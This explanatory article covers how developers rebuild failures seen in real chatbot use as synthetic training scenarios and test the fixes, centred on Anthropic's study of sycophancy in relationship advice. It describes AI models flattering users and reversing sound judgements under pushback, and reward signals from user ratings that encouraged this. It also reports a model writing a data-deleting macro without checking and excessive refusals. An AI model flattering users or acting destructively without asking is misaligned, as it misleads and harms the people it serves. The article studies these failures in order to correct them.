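# Turning failures seen in real AI use into synthetic training scenarios, and checking that the fixes hold

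## Why developers rebuild real failures as artificial conversations

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and so do agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Developers test each new model before releasing it, but they discover some faults only after many people have used it. To fix such a fault, a developer can study the real conversations in which it occurred, write a description of it, have a language model write artificial conversations that set up the same situation, and train the next model on them. The next model may well do better on the artificial conversations, but it is harder to find out whether it also does better with real users.

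### Post-training and graders

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Most of a chatbot's conversational behavior comes from the training that follows, called post-training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of post-training for ChatGPT. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. For a prompt q and an ideal response made up of the pieces y₁ to y_N, training lowers the sum of −log p(yᵢ | q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), which makes each piece more probable given the prompt and the pieces before it. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a scoring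 system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization is a widely used version of reinforcement learning, and *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, includes it among the standard techniques. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response is rated by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, training reinforces the first two and discourages the rest. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from the prompt, so developers trying to remove a failure need prompts on which the model fails some of the time but not always.

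*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu and Qian, 2025) divides the data available for scoring responses into human annotations, preferences that AI systems help to supply, and tasks whose answers a program can verify. A program can verify that computer code runs but not that advice to a quarrelling couple was fair, and human annotation is slow and expensive. For matters of conduct, developers therefore often use a grader, a language model that labels or scores another model's responses according to written instructions. Language models can also produce much of the training material. Anthropic has Claude write practice conversations and suitable responses, and rank possible responses, by the standard of the company's "constitution", a long document on how Claude should behave. The written instructions matter a great deal because a grader is unlikely to penalise a fault that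 they leave out.

### Sycophancy, the running example

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. In an invented example, a user writes that her sister has ignored two messages since Friday and asks whether the sister is punishing her. The model answers that two unanswered messages over a weekend prove very little, and suggests a phone call. The user objects that the model doesn't know her sister, who always does this. The model then says that the user is right, that the silence is manipulative, and that she should stop making an effort.

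The objection added a little new information, but not nearly enough to settle what the sister meant. The main change was that the user was displeased. A trigger pattern is a feature of the conversation that accompanies a failure, in this case the user's criticism of the first answer.

A developer's tests can miss sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it in April 2025, because the model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Test results before the release had generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

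### The loop from real use to retraining

"Production traffic" is developers' term for the conversations and agent sessions that real users have with a released model. Repairing a failure takes five steps, beginning in production traffic and, if all goes well, ending there too.

Developers first search production traffic for conversations that went wrong. They usually have language models do the reading, since no staff could read millions of transcripts. For example, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had OpenAI's models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. Developers then write a description of the fault, called the named failure. For the exchange about the sister, they might write that the model gives up a sound judgement when the user objects without good evidence. They base the rest of their work on this description.

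In the third step, the developers rebuild the failure. They give a language model the description, perhaps with a list of trigger patterns, and it writes synthetic scenarios, which are artificial prompts or conversations for training or testing. One scenario might be about a brother who owes money, and another about a curt email from a colleague. In the fourth step, the developers train the new model on these scenarios, typically by having it write responses that a grader scores. In the fifth step, they check whether the failure has become rarer, and if the result is disappointing, they return to an earlier step.

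Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes using all five steps to reduce sycophancy in relationship advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a process for conversations involving psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. It also has five steps but divides the work differently. OpenAI defines the problem before measuring it, and asks outside clinicians to review the definitions before training begins.

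Retraining is often the slowest way to fix a failure. A developer can also return to an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or change the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. Anthropic mainly used the system prompt to address some weaknesses of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in discussions of suicide and self-harm, and left the training fix for later releases.

### Why not train on the original conversations

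Some developers skip the rebuilding and train directly on real conversations. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, turns users' reactions to its Composer model into reward signals and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on about 14,000 real conversations improved several small models. But Cursor called its practice of training on live data throughout the day "unusual", and there are several reasons to prefer artificial copies.

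Privacy is the most obvious reason to rebuild a real failure as an artificial conversation, though it is easy to overstate. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of six large US developers and concludes that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Developers' own terms therefore permit training on a great many conversations. But developers typically exclude business customers' data, and several let consumers opt out. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), conversations that users delete are also excluded from future training.

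Some of the most serious failures occur in conversations about subjects such as a user's marriage or mental illness, and a developer may hesitate to train on those transcripts even where the terms allow it. Deleting names does not solve the problem. King and colleagues point out that a conversation can reveal how a person came to have an illness as well as the illness itself. A synthetic scenario can reproduce the pattern of a failure without exposing the person, provided that the model writing it does not copy recognisable details. Privacy also limits who may read the original conversations. In its work on personal guidance, Anthropic relied on automated graders, and its staff read only a small number of conversations, from users who had given permission.

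A second reason is that some failures are rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the model handles only some of those messages badly. That is still many people, since King and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.07% of that is about half a million. But the relevant messages are hard to pick out. Suppose a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of all others. Among a million messages, 100 of them relevant, it will find 99 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A developer with fewer users, or one concerned with a failure that arises mainly in a less common language, may have very few real examples. A language model can write thousands of scenarios from a handful of examples, although that many variations on so few may not add much.

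Artificial conversations also let developers control what varies. A real transcript has one user, one subject and one course of events. In a synthetic scenario, developers can keep the subject, such as a quarrel with a sister, and remove the user's objection. They can also strengthen the objection until the model gives way about half the time, the rate that gives reinforcement learning the most signal. Developers can include cases in which the user objects and is right, too. Without these cases, a model could score well by never changing its position, and training would over-correct, replacing the original fault with its opposite.

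Rebuilding a failure also lets developers control how the conversation continues. They can use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user's side, to react to a new model's answer, which the user in a transcript cannot do. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained mainly on real conversations but used simulated users for mathematics, because they knew of no public collection of real conversations about complex reasoning. Their simulated users pointed to a faulty step without supplying the correction. Such simulations may not be realistic. Jackson and colleagues, who also train in simulated coding environments, find the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it, and give this as their main reason for training on real users as well.

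The last reason is that an old transcript contains an old model's replies. Fine-tuning a new model on the exchange about the sister as it stands would teach it to give in, so someone must first write a better ending. Old replies are also less suitable for reinforcement learning, which works best on responses that the model in training wrote itself. Researchers call such data on-policy, and data from any other source off-policy. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) organises the field mainly by this distinction.

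Developers can work around the problem, but each method has a drawback. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the replies that OpenAI's older models had written, and accepted a training objective that only approximates the one they wanted. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages and had the model they were training, a version of Meta's Llama, write all the replies anew. But a real user's second message responds to the reply that the user saw. If someone wrote "you forgot the second question" and the new reply answers both questions, the conversation no longer makes sense. Cursor avoids most of this by releasing new versions so often that the model that produced the data and the model in training are nearly the same. Few developers of general chatbots could easily release versions that often.

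Users' reactions to real conversations are a flawed source of scores for sycophancy because people often like being agreed with. The GPT-4o update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably contributed to the model's flattery. A grader with written instructions against flattery doesn't rely on users' approval in the same way, but the developers must have described the fault correctly.

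### Three collections of conversations

Developers work with three collections of conversations in this loop, including production traffic and the synthetic training set. Production traffic is where they want the model to improve. It contains every sort of request, in whatever proportions people make them, and it changes as people find new uses for the model. The synthetic training set consists of scenarios written for the repair, and developers deliberately include many examples of the failure, or at least of situations likely to cause it.

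Developers compare the old model with the new one on a test set, which they can build in several ways. A language model may write it from the same description as the training set, in which case a good score may show little more than that the model learned from its training. The test set may also come from real use. OpenAI, for example, takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Developers may also choose hard cases on purpose. OpenAI built its tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

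The central question is when an improvement on the synthetic training set or the test set is evidence of an improvement in production traffic. OpenAI's work on mental health shows that the answer can matter even when a fix works. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of responses that fell short of the company's standard dropped from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%. In production traffic, OpenAI estimated a cut of 65% for challenging conversations on the same subject. Both figures show an improvement, but someone relying on the test alone would have expected about a third as many bad responses to remain in production as OpenAI's estimate implies.

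## A worked case: sycophancy in relationship advice

On 30 April 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people ask Claude for personal advice. It had found that Claude was unusually sycophantic in conversations about relationships, and had trained its next models on synthetic scenarios meant to correct this. On a test built from real conversations, one of the new models was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor.

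### The sample

Anthropic began with a random sample of 1 million conversations on claude.ai, its chat website, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations. A classifier, in this case a language model following written instructions, then picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. Users had to be asking what they themselves should do, not just requesting facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations qualified, or roughly 6%.

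The original sample averaged about 1.6 conversations per user, but after filtering, a user with ten conversations counted no more than a user with one. The study's percentages are therefore closer to a survey of users than to a measurement of production traffic, and they may understate anything that happens mainly to people who consult Claude often.

They also cover only Claude's users, whom Anthropic does not consider representative of the population. In *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils de vie*, an article for the French technology site Clubic, Guyot (2026) reports that nearly 15% of conversations with ChatGPT are about life advice. That is more than twice Anthropic's share, but the two figures may be based on different definitions of advice as well as different users.

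Anthropic sorted the 38,000 conversations into nine domains by main topic. Health and wellness accounted for 27%, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

### How Anthropic measured sycophancy

Another classifier judged whether Claude had been sycophantic by checking whether it was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly regardless of what the user wanted to hear. In relationship conversations, Claude typically erred by confidently judging someone who was not there. It agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account, or it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness at their request.

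*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides experimental evidence that such answers do harm. In one of its experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model. Sycophantic responses left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or change their behavior. Sycophancy also increased their trust in the model, so the people it affects may be among the least likely to report a problem.

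The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may have misclassified some conversations. It was given the same one-sided accounts as Claude, so it could detect whether Claude had claimed more than an account supported, but not whether a user's partner really was manipulative.

An earlier Anthropic study gives a rough idea of how well such classifiers work. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), three people labelled 100 conversations for whether Claude had resisted something the user said or asked for, and their labels agreed with Claude's in 89.8% of cases. That study used an older and smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its question was easier, because it is usually plain from the text whether Claude resisted. Judging sycophancy requires deciding whether Claude should have resisted.

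Errors of this size can change a low percentage considerably. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A measured rate of 9% would then mean a true rate of 4.7%, and a measured rate of 25% would mean a true rate of 23.5%. If the classifier had the same error rates in every domain, the real contrast between domains would be even larger than the measured one. But its error rates may have differed by domain. A classifier that mislabels sympathy as agreement would wrongly flag a larger share of conversations about breaches of trust and family quarrels than of conversations about pensions.

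### Why Anthropic chose relationships

The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations.

ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), a news report on the study, adds that spirituality made up less than 5% of guidance conversations and that relationships generated three times as many. Spirituality's share must therefore have been about 4%. We can use that figure to estimate how the sycophantic conversations were distributed, which Anthropic's post does not give.

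| Domain | Share of guidance conversations | Rate of sycophancy | Sycophantic conversations (estimate) | Share of all sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | 1,130 | 33% |
| Spirituality | about 4% | 38% | 570 | 17% |
| The other seven domains | about 84% | about 5% | 1,690 | 50% |
| All guidance | 100% | 9% | 3,390 | 100% |

Relationship advice thus accounts for about a third of all sycophantic conversations. Anthropic rounded its percentages, so the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 37%. Even if the new training had removed sycophancy from relationship advice and changed nothing else, about two-thirds of the sycophantic conversations would have remained.

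Counting conversations is a reasonable way to choose a target, but it treats every case as equally harmful. ThePrint reports that Anthropic rated 94% of legal questions and 81% of health questions as high-stakes or extremely high-stakes. A flattering answer about an immigration application could do more damage than several about an ambiguous text message. Anthropic says it plans evaluations for high-stakes domains, but it did not weight its choice of target by likely harm.

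The figure for spirituality is also somewhat hard to interpret. When users asked for tarot or astrological readings, Claude sometimes played the fortune teller and made the predictions they were hoping for. These users had arguably asked for a performance, and whether a pleasing one is sycophantic depends on how seriously the user takes it. Anthropic hopes to extend its work to these conversations later.

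### Testing the diagnosis

To find out why sycophancy was so common in relationship advice, Anthropic examined how users behaved in these conversations. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. A possible explanation is that Claude is sycophantic more often about relationships because users push back more often.

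Anthropic did not publish a calculation of how much of the difference this could explain, but its figures are enough for a rough one. Let r be the share of conversations in which the user pushes back. If nothing else mattered, the rate of sycophancy would be:

r × 18% + (1 − r) × 9%

With r at 21%, as in relationships, the formula gives 10.9%. With r at 15%, it gives 10.4%. More frequent pushback therefore explains about half a percentage point of the 16-point gap between the measured rate for relationships and the average for all guidance. Even if every user with a relationship problem had pushed back, the formula would give only 18%, well below the measured 25%.

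The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The formula predicts a rate above 10% for guidance as a whole, but Anthropic measured 9%, the same as its rate for conversations without pushback. Rounding alone can't explain the difference, so Anthropic may have calculated the figures from different sets of conversations. Still, the inconsistency is only a point or two, while the frequency of pushback leaves about 15 points unexplained.

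Anthropic thinks that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral when a user pushes back and Claude has heard only one side of the story. On this view, a user's objection sways Claude more in a conversation about a sister than in one about a mortgage, because Claude can check the terms of a mortgage but can't hear the sister's version of events.

This may well be right, but the published rates do not separate the effect of pushback from the effect of a one-sided account. To do that, Anthropic would need to give the rates of sycophancy with and without pushback for relationship conversations alone. Two hypothetical cases give an idea of the possibilities:

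- If pushback doubles the rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, as it does in Anthropic's general figures, the rate would be about 21% without pushback and 41% with it. About two-thirds of the sycophantic relationship conversations would then contain no pushback at all.
- If relationship conversations without pushback are no worse than others, at 9%, Claude would have to be sycophantic in about 85% of those with pushback to bring the average up to 25%.

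The second case seems unlikely. Something about relationship conversations probably makes Claude more sycophantic even when the user doesn't object to what it says. A plausible cause is that Claude hears only the user's side of the story.

Conversation length may also help explain why sycophancy was more common in relationship advice. ThePrint reports that relationship conversations averaged 22 turns, while those about parenting averaged fewer than 7 and had pushback in only 7.9% of cases. Anthropic counted conversations that included sycophantic behavior, so a longer conversation had more opportunities to be counted. Suppose every turn carried the same small risk, giving a 25% chance of at least one sycophantic reply over 22 turns. Over 7 turns, the chance would be 1 − 0.75^(7/22), or about 9%. Real turns are not all equally risky, but length alone could in principle produce a difference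 as large as the one Anthropic found. It could also explain part of the link between pushback and sycophancy, since a long conversation leaves more room for both. However, some conversations are presumably long because the user kept objecting.

Anthropic's 21% figure also depends on what it counted as pushback. ThePrint reports that 15% of users across all domains pushed back on Claude's analysis outright, while 38% added new details partway through to redirect it. Anthropic's examples of pushback include users who supply a flood of one-sided detail, but if the 21% covers only outright objections, it leaves out many users who may have swayed Claude less openly.

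If most sycophantic relationship conversations contain no objection from the user, scenarios built around objections reproduce only a minority of the failures. A model trained on them could learn to keep its position when the user argues but still accept the user's account in its first reply. Training the model to resist pressure might also make it more careful about one-sided accounts in general, but the diagnosis doesn't guarantee that.

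### From trigger patterns to training

Anthropic identified how people pushed back in conversations where Claude became sycophantic, and used these trigger patterns to build synthetic scenarios about relationships. It gives two examples of the patterns, criticizing Claude's first assessment and supplying large amounts of one-sided detail. In the invented case of the user whose sister has not replied, the user might follow the first pattern by objecting that Claude doesn't understand her family. She might follow the second by listing six times her sister let her down, without mentioning any times she let her sister down.

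For each scenario, Claude produced two responses. A separate instance of Claude then graded how well Claude had followed Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. This standard is much broader than avoiding sycophancy, since it also covers honesty and respect for people's autonomy.

A broad standard partly protects against over-correction, because a response that stubbornly ignored a good objection should lose marks even though it isn't sycophantic. But a single grade can combine many qualities, so a warm, well-organised response that gives in slightly might score higher than a blunt one that doesn't. The grader may also share the weaknesses of the model it grades. If Claude tends to treat a long and detailed complaint as strong evidence, another instance of Claude may not notice the mistake.

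Anthropic's post does not explain how the grades changed the model. If the company used something like Group Relative Policy Optimization with groups of two responses, any two unequal scores would become ratings of +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse, however small the difference between the scores.

Trigger patterns are useful here because a pair of responses with equal scores teaches the model nothing. Suppose the grader passes or fails each response, and the model fails with probability p. The chance that one response passes and the other fails is 2p(1 − p), which is 16% at a failure rate of 9%, 38% at 25%, and 50% at 50%. With ordinary requests for guidance, most of the computation would go into pairs in which both responses were acceptable. Finer grades would produce fewer ties, but many of the differences in score would have little to do with sycophancy.

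The post leaves out several details that an outside researcher would need to repeat or assess the training:

- the number of scenarios, and how much of the models' training they made up
- the full list of trigger patterns, and how often each one appeared
- how long the scenarios were, and whether the user objected once or many times
- how closely the scenarios resembled real conversations, and whether anyone checked
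- whether some scenarios contained objections that deserved to change Claude's mind

Scenario length may be especially important because real relationship conversations average 22 turns. A user who keeps returning to the same grievance over a long conversation puts a different kind of pressure on a model than one who objects once in a short exchange.

### The test on real conversations

Anthropic measured the improvement using real conversations rather than relying on synthetic scenarios. Users share a conversation with the company when they click the thumbs up or thumbs down button at the bottom of one of Claude's responses. From the conversations shared this way, Anthropic selected requests for personal guidance in which earlier models had been sycophantic. ThePrint reports that the pool contained 100,000 feedback conversations, also from March and April 2026.

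Anthropic then gave part of each conversation to a new model by prefilling, so that the model read the earlier replies as its own, and graded what it wrote next. In the case of the sister, those replies might already have called her silence manipulative, and the new model could either continue in that direction or change course. Changing course is harder because Claude tries to be consistent within a conversation. Anthropic calls this method stress-testing and compares it to steering a ship that is already moving.

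Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Opus 4.7 and another new model, Mythos Preview, were also less sycophantic across personal guidance as a whole. In one conversation Anthropic describes, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept reversing its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages themselves were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another, a user who wanted praise for their writing eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview said it did not have enough information to judge.

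The newer models' replies are plainly better, and the one about the text messages uses evidence from earlier in the conversation instead of just holding its position. But both examples compare a model from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line with a larger model. A more capable model might have used the earlier remarks about anxiety without any special training against sycophancy.

Real users wrote the messages in the test, so the new models could not have done well merely by recognising the style of the synthetic scenarios. But every conversation in the test had already gone wrong with an earlier model, and its user had chosen to send feedback, so the halving does not mean that the rate among ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. The error bars on Anthropic's results are Wilson confidence intervals, which show how far a percentage might be off because the number of cases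 is limited. They do not account for an unrepresentative selection or a mistaken grader.

It is also unclear how much the synthetic scenarios contributed. Many things change between model generations, and Anthropic says it cannot make causal claims about the new data because it had no counterfactual. The most direct way to measure the contribution would be to train a second version of Opus 4.7 in the same way but without the relationship scenarios, then give both versions the same test. Any difference beyond chance would be the effect of the scenarios.

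Without a control model, the gains in other domains are hard to interpret. Anthropic describes them as a sign that the improvement in relationship guidance generalised. But Opus 4.7 could also be less sycophantic for unrelated reasons, such as better reasoning or other changes to its training. Comparing the domains would not show which explanation is right. For example, if sycophancy had fallen by 50% in relationship guidance and by 40% elsewhere, the scenarios might have caused only the additional improvement in relationship guidance, or nearly all of the improvement in every domain.

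## What is lost when a failure is named and summarised

Anthropic built its relationship scenarios from trigger patterns, short phrases that each stand for many conversations. A model then generated new conversations to fit the phrases and had to make up whatever details they left out. Some failures are never summarised at all, because nobody notices them.

### Finding failures through users' reactions

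Sheahan looked for unnoticed failures in ChatGPT by studying how users reacted to it. Reasoning models read past conversations from users whose settings allowed this and picked out those in which the user's mood got worse. For each one, these "AI judges" considered whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, and wrote a diagnosis supported by quotations. Models then clustered the diagnoses and summarised the common themes.

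Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. A worsening mood is therefore a useful clue, but most violations may still occur in other conversations. For example, if the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would account for only about 18% of all violations (2 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1)).

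Some of the faults would have been very hard to find without the user's reaction. In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro (a small program that automates spreadsheet work) to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether it should clear a few cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the macro and reported that all the data was gone.

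In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive replies by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, instead of taking the obvious next step. The user eventually told it to stop. Each question was harmless by itself, and a grader that saw one reply at a time would probably have passed all eight.

The method works less well when the person harmed isn't in the conversation. One user wanted help rewriting a message that asked another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges found the conversation only because they took the distress in the draft message as a sign that the user might be distressed. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

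Flattery is harder still, because it often improves the user's mood. Participants in the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than the alternatives. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that people's language usually became slightly more positive during supportive conversations, and that Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of them. Anthropic considers the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but this measure would also record an improvement if a user felt better because Claude had agreed that her sister is impossible.

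Other people may notice the harm before the user does. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what users post about ChatGPT's flattery. Some users welcomed it, and others stopped trusting the model's judgement. One user described people who feel validated in withdrawing from friends who are trying to help, because ChatGPT keeps telling them they are on the right path.

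Not every user who is pleased with a response has been flattered. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyses three collections of human preferences between model responses and finds that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences in validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

A user's displeasure is also hard to interpret. Using real ChatGPT dialogues and the users' own reports, *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) concludes that a user's next message reveals dissatisfaction only "to some extent". *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers poor prompts, refusals and bad answers as possible causes of negative feedback. A user may be angry because the model rightly refused a request. The judge has to decide who was at fault, and stronger models do this better. In Sheahan's tests, GPT-5 was more accurate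 than OpenAI's older o3 model, which was more accurate than o1.

### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

A developer that has found a set of troubling conversations still has to describe what they have in common, preferably without having its staff read them. Anthropic uses a system called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

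1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
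4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. A further model checks these descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, for staff to browse.

In step 4, a model writes the title from the answers produced in step 1, without access to the conversations, so the title is a summary of summaries.

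Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the effect with conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. A player of the game Jailbreak asked why a crew would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online. The player didn't want generic answers, and mocked them by writing "sKiLl ImPrOvEmEnT". Clio's summary included the question and the request to go beyond generic skill improvement, but not the mockery. The cluster title, about advice on competitive gaming strategies and rankings, omitted even the complaint about generic answers, which a developer trying to reduce them would have needed.

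Yet the summary was accurate. Human reviewers judged 96% of 200 such summaries accurate, and they mainly faulted summaries of long conversations for sometimes leaving out some of the user's requests. A summary can pass this test without containing enough to rebuild the conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original accuracy figures apply to questions about topics. Anthropic had not validated Clio in the same way on questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which matter most for sycophancy.

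The minimum cluster size removes rare failures. Willison reports in his blog post *Clio* that Anthropic aims for at least 1,000 users per cluster. At that threshold, a failure that occurs in one conversation in 500 would disappear from a sample of 250,000, because only about 500 conversations would contain it. A more common failure could disappear too if the small model described it in different ways and k-means split it into several clusters that were each too small. Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small on their own, but a merged cluster may combine quite different activities.

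These losses are partly a choice. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate violations of its policies, it skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. The usual protections don't guarantee privacy either. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that private details can leak through them.

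Clio can also supply subjects for new training data. Willison quotes a team member who says Anthropic looks for clusters in which Claude refuses too often, then hires people to write training data on those topics and also generates synthetic data. Anthropic does not train on the conversations themselves for this purpose. Passing on only the topic works well for excessive refusal, because a writer mostly needs to know which harmless subject Claude wrongly avoids. It works much less well for sycophancy, which can occur on any subject and depends on how the conversation unfolds.

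### How the question shapes the name

The name of a failure also depends on how researchers ask about it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups used Anthropic Insights for their own studies. A badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. But people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic.

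According to the appendix, asking a model to name a problem in every conversation is especially risky, because it will name one even when nothing went wrong. The instructions for writing cluster titles make this worse by favouring clear descriptions of harm. Ordinary agreement may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The title also tends to reflect the worst conversations in the cluster rather than the typical ones.

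A model asked to write scenarios about "uncritical sycophancy" would probably invent blatant flattery, even if most of the original conversations contained only mild agreement. Training on those scenarios could leave the mild form unchanged, or teach a model to object when agreement was right. Anthropic recommends letting the model say it found nothing notable, or using a separate classifier to select problem conversations before clustering them. It also advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A classifier with fixed categories is better for counting.

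Fixed categories still depend on how they are defined. The medical service epocrates reports on an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Mental health accounted for 0.21% of them when the researchers counted only conversations in which an identifiable real person sought help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, about 23 times as much, when they counted any conversation with mental health content. Both figures came from the same classifier's scores for the same conversations. A developer that trained only on the narrower group would miss people who mention their despair while asking for something else.

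### Synthetic text with a privacy guarantee

Developers can also avoid descriptions altogether by training a model to imitate users' messages, with a mathematical limit on what it can reveal about any one of them. This limit is called differential privacy. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs:

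Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the output would have been almost as likely without that record, so it reveals little about the person the record came from.

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, applied this to about 180,000 real instructions to chatbots. They trained a generator on the instructions, adding noise to each training update, and used it to write a million artificial ones. The mix of artificial instructions differed from the real mix, so they grouped the artificial ones into 1,000 clusters and counted how many real instructions fell nearest to each cluster. They then added noise to the counts and selected artificial instructions in matching proportions.

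A small model trained on the artificial instructions, with answers written by GPT-3.5, beat a baseline model in 67.8% of comparisons, close to the 68.9% achieved with real instructions and no privacy protection. Correcting the proportions accounted for much of this success, since a similar model without that step scored 62.7%. The privacy guarantee was fairly loose, since e^ε is about 400 at the ε of 5.98 used here. A stricter ε of 2.91 lowered e^ε to about 18 and the score to 65.6%.

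This method keeps far more of the users' wording and mix of requests than a list of cluster titles does. But Yu and colleagues kept only English instructions and discarded the chatbots' replies. In the spreadsheet case, the method would keep the type of request but lose the destructive code and the user's reaction. Extending it to full exchanges is difficult, partly because replies are much longer than instructions and so harder to protect.

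Noise can also hide rare cases. The average cluster contained 180 real instructions, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, so a pattern that appeared in only five instructions would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Later work has focused on using fewer resources and exposing less private data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, finds that private fine-tuning produces high-quality text but requires access to the model's weights, considerable engineering and a lot of computation. It also covers methods that only need to query an existing model. In *DP-RFT* (2026), the generator is never given an individual private record. It produces candidate texts, and the holder of the private data returns noisy votes that serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

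*Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. As *SHIP* (2026) explains, Urania has a model extract an intent summary and keywords from each record, groups the records, and releases only noisy keyword counts for each group. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google researchers used Urania to study what people ask the company's image generator to make. They report that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries, written from common keywords, to summaries without the privacy protection. Very little detail may be enough for an analyst to learn what people are doing, but rebuilding a conversation takes much more.

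### Patterns for an outside evaluator

Developers can also share patterns with people outside the company. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of how models respond to users in a mental health crisis. Axios' *Study* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats from a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns rather than the conversations themselves.

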